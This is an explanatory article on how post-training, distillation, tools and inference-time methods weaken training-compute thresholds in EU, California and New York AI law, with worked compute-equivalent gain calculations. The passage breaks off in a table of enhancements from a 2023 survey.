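# How post-training and inference-time gains weaken training-compute thresholds for AI

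## What do training-compute thresholds count, and what do they leave out?

A training-compute threshold is a legal line based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the threshold take on duties such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and publishing safety plans. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, introduced the first threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. The European Union, California and New York have since written their own thresholds into law.

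These thresholds all assume that models trained with more compute can do more, a pattern that held well for years. Developers have since found ways to improve a model without repeating the most compute-intensive part of its training. They teach it to reason at length before it answers, give it tools, or let it try a problem many times. Researchers measure such an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to produce the same result. How far these gains undermine a legal threshold depends partly on their size and partly on which of the operations behind them count toward the legal total, since only some do.

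### Operations, training and use

Amounts of compute differ so widely that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes a hundred times as many operations as training one with 10^23 FLOP, a difference of two orders of magnitude.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. This produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Inference is running the trained model, which produces its output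 token by token while its parameters stay fixed. A single request takes far less compute than training, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, points out that all the requests over the life of a widely used model can together exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

For most language models a short formula gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

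Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about 4. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token.

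Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to a much smaller real model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

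A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For one model with a billion parameters, the Commission multiplied 370,000 chip-hours by half of the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the hypothetical model above, that margin gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold. Errors of that size matter only for models close to a threshold, whereas post-training and inference-time gains are often a factor of ten or more.

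### Why legislators chose training compute

Regulators needed a measure that would identify the most capable models before anyone had used them, and no other measure available that early worked better than training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for choosing it: it has tracked capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. The link to capability is based on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22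 FLOP.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Erben and colleagues defend the measure but concede that pretraining compute now correlates less strongly with capability. They attribute this to computation at the time of use, training data written by other models, and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

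### The lines in force

The EU has two thresholds with different legal standing. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, appears in the Commission's guidelines but not in the Act itself. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Its provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can qualify below 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice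 can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than that amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no changes, so the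 threshold and the wording on what compute to count remain as first enacted.

These EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

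California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

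New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, including the rule on which compute to count.

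### Which operations enter the total

"Training compute" has no agreed technical definition. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but all three laws also count compute used outside that run. A model whose published figure is just below a legal threshold may therefore still exceed it under the law. The table gives the rules as written, with an interpretation where the texts don't directly address a case.

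| Compute spent on | EU, 10^25 line | EU, 10^23 line | California and New York, 10^26 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| RL: updating the model | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| RL: generating the attempts | Counted, under the general rule | Unclear | Counted, on the natural reading |
| RL: training a separate reward model | Left out | Left out | Not addressed |
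| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Left out | Not addressed |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Not addressed |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Left out | Left out | Not addressed |
| Use by customers | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The two EU columns differ because the European Commission counts compute differently for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts a cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This total excludes tests of the finished model and exploratory experiments that help only through what staff learn from them. A developer can therefore use a great deal of compute to find a better training method without adding any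 of it to the total for the model trained with that method.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, can greatly increase the total. If a developer has a model generate 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the generation of all 100 toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since the developer needed them all to find the ten. Generating the discarded samples can take more compute than the training. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best tenth, generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training only 6 × 10^22. The Commission doesn't count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the web.

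Reinforcement learning has the same structure. The model writes many attempts, a checker or a second model scores them, and the training software uses the scores to update the model's parameters. California and New York explicitly require the total to include compute used for reinforcement learning, which plainly covers generating the attempts. The EU annex on counting doesn't mention the attempts, but they are private, model-written data on which the model then trains, so the general rule and the rule on synthetic data both suggest that they count. The Commission exempts the training of reward models, the auxiliary models that score attempts. As worded, the exemption doesn't cover running a reward model, which could take more compute than training it if the model is large.

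The two state laws give much less detail on everything else. The total "shall include" the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. Neither legislature mentioned synthetic data. Generating text specifically for a training run might count toward that run's compute or as a separate activity, and there is no official guidance comparable to the EU's annex to settle which.

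Distillation is the largest gap in what the thresholds count. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. It does count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private data, but this takes far less compute than training the teacher. For example, a teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, might generate a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 1.8 × 10^23. The student's total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's upper threshold, even though it has learned some of what the teacher gained from a far larger training run.

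The size of this loophole depends on who does the distilling. The guidelines treat a company's further development of its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and another. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller variant remains a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from met the test. A company's distilled version of its own flagship may therefore stay legally tied to the flagship. A student model trained by another company has no such tie, so none of the parent's compute counts toward its total. The first version of New York's law closed this loophole by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, as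 Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, but the 2026 amendment removed that clause to match California's law.

### When someone else modifies the model

Much post-training happens outside the company that pretrained the model, especially when that company has published the model's parameters. The Commission did not want every such change to make the modifier a new provider with a full set of duties. Under its guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

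Under the formula above, a third of the compute means about a third of the tokens, because the number of parameters is the same in the original training and in the modification. To become the provider of the hypothetical 9 × 10^24 model, a modifier would have to use more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative test because a fixed number would have covered trivial changes to large models and excluded thorough reworkings of small ones.

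A modifier often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. This substitute can be far stricter than the ordinary test. The hypothetical model is below 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier that did not know the model's training compute would reach the substitute threshold with a ninetieth of the compute that the ordinary test allows.

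The modifier's duties, such as documenting the changes and the new data, cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it described as "primarily forward-looking".

The rule assumes that a modification's share of the compute indicates how much it changes the model. The main thresholds rest on the same assumption, but it is weaker here because reinforcement learning can transform a model's performance on difficult problems with a small fraction of the pretraining compute. The rule also fits poorly with the 10^25 threshold. If an outside company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the hypothetical model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet the addition is less than a third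 of the original compute, so the company would not be a provider under the indicative test. For this situation, the guidelines provide only the general proviso that each case needs its own assessment.

California and New York have no one-third rule. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 has no similar provision. Both states define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. A company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside that definition, though this is arguable because the counting rule refers to modifications of a preceding model.

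### Are the rules silent on inference?

Critics of thresholds often object that the law ignores inference altogether. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and describes each one's treatment of inference as "Silent". This is correct as a statement about duties. None of these regimes imposes an obligation based on how much compute someone spends running a model, and neither does California or New York.

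The EU's 10^25 threshold counts some inference as well as training. Generating synthetic data is inference, because the model produces text with its parameters fixed, exactly as it does for a customer. The Commission adds those operations to the total whenever they produce private training data. Operations therefore count when their output feeds back into the model's parameters, but not when it goes to a user. Recital 111 draws the line at activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The guidelines extend it somewhat, because providers must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, so further training after release still adds to it.

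EU law also has provisions on how a model is used, separate from the compute count. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it considers criteria including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider contesting the presumption for a model above the threshold is "strongly advised" to describe the expected tool use and context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once). These provisions let officials consider what a model can do when well equipped, but they don't change the number that triggers the presumption.

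### Negligible, counted and uncounted compute

The effect of an improvement on a threshold depends on which of three costs it carries.

Some gains use almost no training compute. A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for working through a task, uses none. A short round of fine-tuning uses some, which every regime counts, but it adds very little to the total. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of its pretraining compute.

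Other gains use a noticeable amount of compute, and the threshold counts it. If the developer of the same model has it generate a trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and trains it on all of them, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the updates take 6 × 10^23. This raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^24. Generating and training on another half-trillion tokens would bring it past 10^25. In this case the threshold works as its drafters intended, although it counts only the operations and doesn't measure how much they improved the model.

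Other gains require compute when the model is used, and no regime counts that compute, however large it grows. If customers generate a trillion tokens a day with the hypothetical model, they use as much compute in 45 days as its developer used for pretraining, but the total counted under the law doesn't change. It also doesn't change if one customer uses a thousand times the usual compute on a single hard problem.

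Whether compute counts toward a threshold can depend on how the output is used. The EU counts the compute for all 100 answers when a developer samples them and trains on the best, but nobody counts it when a user samples 100 answers and reads the best. Reasoning models, which RL has trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, use both kinds of compute. The developer's one-time RL training counts, but the compute used to generate each long answer for a user does not.

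## How is an improvement converted into an equivalent amount of training compute?

Legal thresholds are set in FLOP, but researchers usually report a new technique's effect as a change in a test score. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress, so scores alone don't show how far a technique raises a model above the performance expected from its training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The paper applies this measure to "post-training enhancements", meaning anything that improves a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it on chosen data or giving it a web browser.

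The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model that has the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher score.
4. Divide C' by C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, dividing the compute between parameters and training tokens to maximize the score.

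Suppose a model trained with C = 10^24 FLOP scores 60% with an enhancement, and a plain model would need C' = 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C'/C, or 5. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the term "effective compute" for the gain multiplied by the actual training compute, here 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The legal total is C + E, where E is the compute used for the enhancement that counts toward the threshold. If E is large, C'/(C + E) is a fairer ratio for judging a threshold. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, E was typically below 1% of C and made almost no difference.

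### Comparing a small enhanced model with a large plain one

Finding C' is the difficult step, because hardly anyone trains a larger plain model just to make the comparison. Sometimes a suitable one already exists. Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM that researchers fine-tuned on scientific papers, using a cleaning method that preserved the mathematical notation. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the Minerva model with 8 billion parameters outscored the plain PaLM with 540 billion. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger PaLM took 67 times as much compute to train as the smaller one. If plain models keep improving with compute, a plain model would need still more than that to match the small Minerva, so the CEG is above 67. In general:

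CEG > (compute of the larger plain model) / (compute of the smaller enhanced model)

This bound assumes that scores rise with compute, but not how fast. It can be far below the true value, since "more than 67" could mean 70 or 7,000. Where several pairs of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio. That is the right choice if all the lower bounds are true, but it also favours pairs in which the larger model happened to do badly.

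### Converting points into a multiple of compute

A point estimate depends on the shape of the relationship between compute and score. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b:

S(C) = a + b × log10(C)

If the enhancement adds d points, C' is the compute at which the plain model's score has also risen by d:

b × log10(C') − b × log10(C) = d

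Dividing by b gives log10(C'/C) = d/b, and therefore:

CEG = C'/C = 10^(d/b)

Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to process supervision, a way of training a verifier, which is a model that rates candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. Developers had usually trained verifiers to predict whether the final answer was correct, which rewards them for approving bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues instead trained the verifier on people's judgments of each reasoning step. This raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 52% to about 60%. A model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute solved 72% with the ordinary kind of verifier.

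The extra compute therefore added 20 points, or b = 20/log10(200) ≈ 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The CEG of process supervision is 10^(8/8.7) ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8. Since the comparison model already had a verifier, this figure reflects only the change in how the verifier was trained.

The CEG is fairly insensitive to the estimate that the larger model used 200 times the compute. It would be 6 if the larger model had used 100 times the compute, and 11 if it had used 400 times. The slope matters much more. If the 200-fold increase had raised the score by only 10 points, the same 8-point gain would give a CEG of about 70.

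The slope of accuracy against training compute differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives a slope of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for models above 10^24 FLOP. The slope is about 17 points on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, though the data there are much noisier. At those rates, an enhancement that added 24 points would have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 100 on GPQA Diamond and 26 on MATH Level 5.

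### Replacing the line with a curve

A straight line can't hold over the whole range, because no score can exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses a sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that is flat at low scores, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, a simple version is:

S(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log10(C) − m)))

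Here m marks the compute at which the model scores 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for compute gives:

log10(C) = m + (1/k) × ln(S / (1 − S))

Epoch AI's researchers fitted such a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of one model family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then inverted the curve to find C', the compute corresponding to a reasoning model's score, and divided C' by the training compute of that model's non-reasoning counterpart.

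The choice of curve matters most at high scores. A sigmoid with k = 1 has a midpoint slope of 25 points per tenfold increase in compute. A rise from 50% to 70% has a CEG of 7 on this sigmoid and 6 on a straight line with the same slope. A rise from 75% to 95% still has a CEG of 6 on the straight line, but 70 on the sigmoid, because the last few points take much more compute. The sigmoid is more realistic, but it magnifies errors near the ceiling. If the enhanced model had scored 97% instead of 95%, the sigmoid estimate would rise from 70 to about 240.

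Fitting a sigmoid also requires more data than most developers publish. Epoch AI found too few usable models in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families. Even within a single family, newer models benefit from better training methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve therefore overstates the effect of compute, which makes the slope too steep and the CEG too low. Very large values of C' are also hypothetical, since there may not be enough text to train the equivalent plain model.

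### Where the measure fails

The straight-line formula divides by b, so it gives enormous values when extra pretraining barely raises the score. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the plain PaLM models and calculated the CEG of Minerva's fine-tuning, both alone and with majority voting. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer.

| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with majority voting added |
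|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 |

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP had a CEG of 1,200,000, matching it without the enhancements would take a training run of more than 10^30 FLOP, over a hundred thousand times the EU's upper threshold. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is the wrong model. The MATH figure mostly reflects how slowly plain PaLM improved at competition mathematics as it grew. On MMLU-STEM, which covers more subjects, the same two enhancements gave a CEG of 12.

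Sometimes no equivalent amount of compute exists. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, note that the gain may be undefined where the baseline has plateaued. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments that added copies of the MATH test to the pretraining data, which improved results on the test without a real improvement in ability. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower prediction error on the test than the paper's scaling law predicts for clean data at any amount of compute.

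Baseline scores can also fall as models get larger. On Aqua, a set of algebra word problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. When Davidson and colleagues applied the formula to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, they got a meaningless CEG of 0.05 even though the prompting improved the score.

Poorly trained baselines cause a less obvious error. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a well-trained model with the same compute would have. This made extra compute look less useful and enhancements look better. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on several benchmarks. With models that were probably better trained, they estimated between 1.2 and 2 on seven other benchmarks. Those benchmarks were also less mathematical,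 so PaLM's training explains only part of the difference. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did not share a single curve of score against compute on most tasks. A given amount of compute therefore doesn't correspond to one plain score unless model size is also fixed.

Models from different developers also differ in architecture and data, and researchers often have to guess how much compute they took. For one estimate, Davidson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT had taken between 4 and 24 times as much compute as the smaller model Orca, and settled on 10. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) puts such models on a common scale by calculating how much compute one reference family would need to match each of them. The results then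 depend on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a projected series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, the design behind most current language models.

A model may also score higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test. To remove that advantage, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving every model some training on the task before comparing them.

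Published gains are probably biased upward because researchers tend to test their techniques on benchmarks where they work well. They are also more likely to include larger models without the technique when the comparison makes the technique look good. Many enhancements improve only a narrow range of tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to improve performance broadly. A CEG of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model as capable overall as one trained with five times the compute. This matters for thresholds because legislators chose training compute as a proxy for general capability.

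The CEG doesn't apply to some tasks. With the right software and equipment, a language model can run chemistry experiments or play Minecraft, but no amount of pretraining would let a model without them do either. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

### How much more compute, or how much less?

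The CEG as defined so far is the extra compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. For a threshold, it is more useful to know how much less compute an enhanced model can use and still match a plain model trained with exactly the threshold amount. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as equally valid, but warn that they give different values when the gain varies with scale. Gundlach and colleagues use the second, defining the gain as a function f(C) such that the improved method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly distinguishes a "performance effect", which gives every developer more capability for the same compute, from an "access effect", which lets developers with less compute reach a given capability.

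The difference is easy to calculate with two straight lines. Suppose the plain model gains b₀ points per tenfold increase in compute, the enhanced model gains b₁, and the enhanced model is d points ahead at compute C. Then:

Extra compute the plain model needs = 10^(d/b₀)

Saving for the enhanced model = 10^(d/b₁)

If the lines are parallel, b₀ equals b₁ and the answers agree. Suppose instead that plain models gain 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute and enhanced models gain 15. At 10^25 FLOP, the plain model scores 50 and the enhanced one 65. A plain model would need 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute to score 65. But an enhanced model needs 10^24 FLOP to score 50, which is only 10 times less than the plain model needs. If we divided the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 32, we would conclude that an enhanced model could score 50 with 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, when it would score only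 about 43.

The same example shows why the scale of the measurement matters. At 10^24 FLOP, the enhanced model leads by 10 points, and a plain model would need ten times the compute to match it. This tenfold factor equals the saving at the threshold because both compare the same two models. At 10^22 FLOP, both models score 20, so an experiment at that scale would show no gain.

In practice, gains vary with scale, and not always in the same direction. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 7.9-fold gain at one level of performance and a 29-fold gain at a higher one. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the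 larger. The gain from layer normalisation, a way of stabilising training, fell from 1.84 to 1.42.

All of those are changes to pretraining, and there is less evidence on post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) applied one post-training recipe to successive pretraining checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model and found that the gains depended on how much pretraining the model had already had. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) split fixed budgets between pretraining and RL for models with 20 to 680 million parameters. For getting the first answer correct, the best split gave RL a larger share as the budget grew. But the larger models gained almost nothing from RL when the measure was whether any of 16 answers was correct, and more pretraining could help them more. The exchange rate between RL and pretraining therefore depends on the budget, the model's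 size and the scoring method.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that nobody yet has a clean curve of compute-equivalent gain against compute for RL on reasoning, but that such RL probably works better at larger scales. If so, gains measured on the largest models overstate how far below a threshold a developer could go. The notes also argue that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better under scale-dependent progress than earlier estimates implied.

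The difference between saving compute and reaching higher capabilities is clearest with distillation. A student model can match a much larger model trained without distillation while using far less compute of its own. But Epoch AI points out that if developers have only trained models up to 10^25 FLOP, distillation doesn't let them reach higher capabilities with 10^25 FLOP.

### Why separate gains can't simply be multiplied

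Two enhancements with gains of 5 and 10 don't necessarily give 50 together. Under the straight-line formula, multiplying the gains means assuming that their points add up:

10^(d₁/b) × 10^(d₂/b) = 10^((d₁ + d₂)/b)

The points gained from different techniques often can't be added together, because the techniques can correct the same mistakes. A calculator and majority voting both reduce arithmetic errors, so a model that already has one benefits less from the other. Davidson and colleagues suspected strongly diminishing returns when several enhancements target the same task, but few studies reported the gains from enhancements both separately and combined.

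Experiments on pretraining give some idea of the possible error. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the value of individual components of a modern transformer by replacing them one at a time. They multiplied these values by the gain from switching from LSTMs, which predicted a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. For four components introduced since the first transformers, they predicted 3.55 and measured 1.33. Part of that gap comes from the method, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted scaling curves gives 2.7. They suggest that removing one part from a system built around it does more harm than replacing all the parts together, which would inflate the estimated value of each part.

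Sanderson and colleagues added components to a simpler baseline and found little overlap. In their smaller model, three changes gave separate gains of 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06, which multiply to 3.65, and a combined gain of 3.48. In the larger model, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80. Overlap therefore depends on the techniques and the baseline, so no standard discount would correct for it.

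The only reliable way to estimate the gain from a combination of techniques is to test the whole combination against a model without them, on the same benchmark and at the relevant scale. Even a single technique's multiplier varies between benchmarks. In the Minerva estimates, adding majority voting to fine-tuning multiplied the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8k.

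## How much do tools, scaffolds and answer selection add?

The cheapest ways to improve a finished model change its parameters only slightly or not at all. A developer can let the model call other software, run it in a loop where it acts and sees the results, or have it produce many answers and submit the best one. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning the model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The figures are dated, since they describe models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, but the study remains the main attempt to express such gains in units of training compute. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use far stronger models but report only test scores.

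### Calling a tool

A language model produces only text, so it uses a calculator by writing a request that other software recognises. The software pauses the model, does the calculation and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Models use search engines and code interpreters in the same way.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Its developers had a base model insert possible tool requests into ordinary text. They ran the requests, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP used for pretraining, and that tool use left inference compute about the same. Their estimate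 excludes the compute used to write and test the requests. The EU would probably count that compute toward its upper threshold as synthetic data generation.

Toolformer outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than 20 times as much as Toolformer's underlying model, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 20. On general question answering, the best available comparison gave a CEG of more than 7. Toolformer's translation did not improve, even though it could use a translation tool.

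### Picking the best of many answers

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will almost certainly produce a correct solution in 100 independent attempts, but recognising it is difficult. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to do this for arithmetic word problems. They had a language model attempt 7,500 practice problems and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict whether each solution was correct. On a new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier rated them.

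Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute. With it, a model of about 6 billion parameters did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that was only fine-tuned on correct solutions, which gives a CEG of more than 26. Inference took about 200 times as much compute, because the system had to write and rate 100 solutions instead of writing one.

That multiple is large for a company serving millions of users, but someone who needs only one good answer can easily supply the compute, which is tiny compared with training. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section wrote a 500-token solution, it would use 10^14 FLOP. Two hundred such solutions would use 2 × 10^16 FLOP, about two billionths of the model's pretraining compute.

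### Running the model in a loop

An agent scaffold is software that gives the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. When the record grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold has to shorten it or store parts of it elsewhere.

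LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) adds a search to this loop. The model proposes several next steps, which the software explores as branches of a tree. For a programming problem, the software runs each draft program against tests. The model then rates how promising each branch is and notes what went wrong in failed attempts, and the software uses the ratings to decide which branch to extend.

LATS needs no fine-tuning. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the CEG was more than 10. They also estimated that LATS took about 80 times as much inference compute as the plain model. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they calculated a CEG of about 400, but they had only two data points for the scaling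 line and considered the figure very uncertain.

### The range of gains in the 2023 survey

Gains and costs varied widely among the other enhancements in the survey.

| Enhancement | CEG | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: using a web browser | About 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | About the same |
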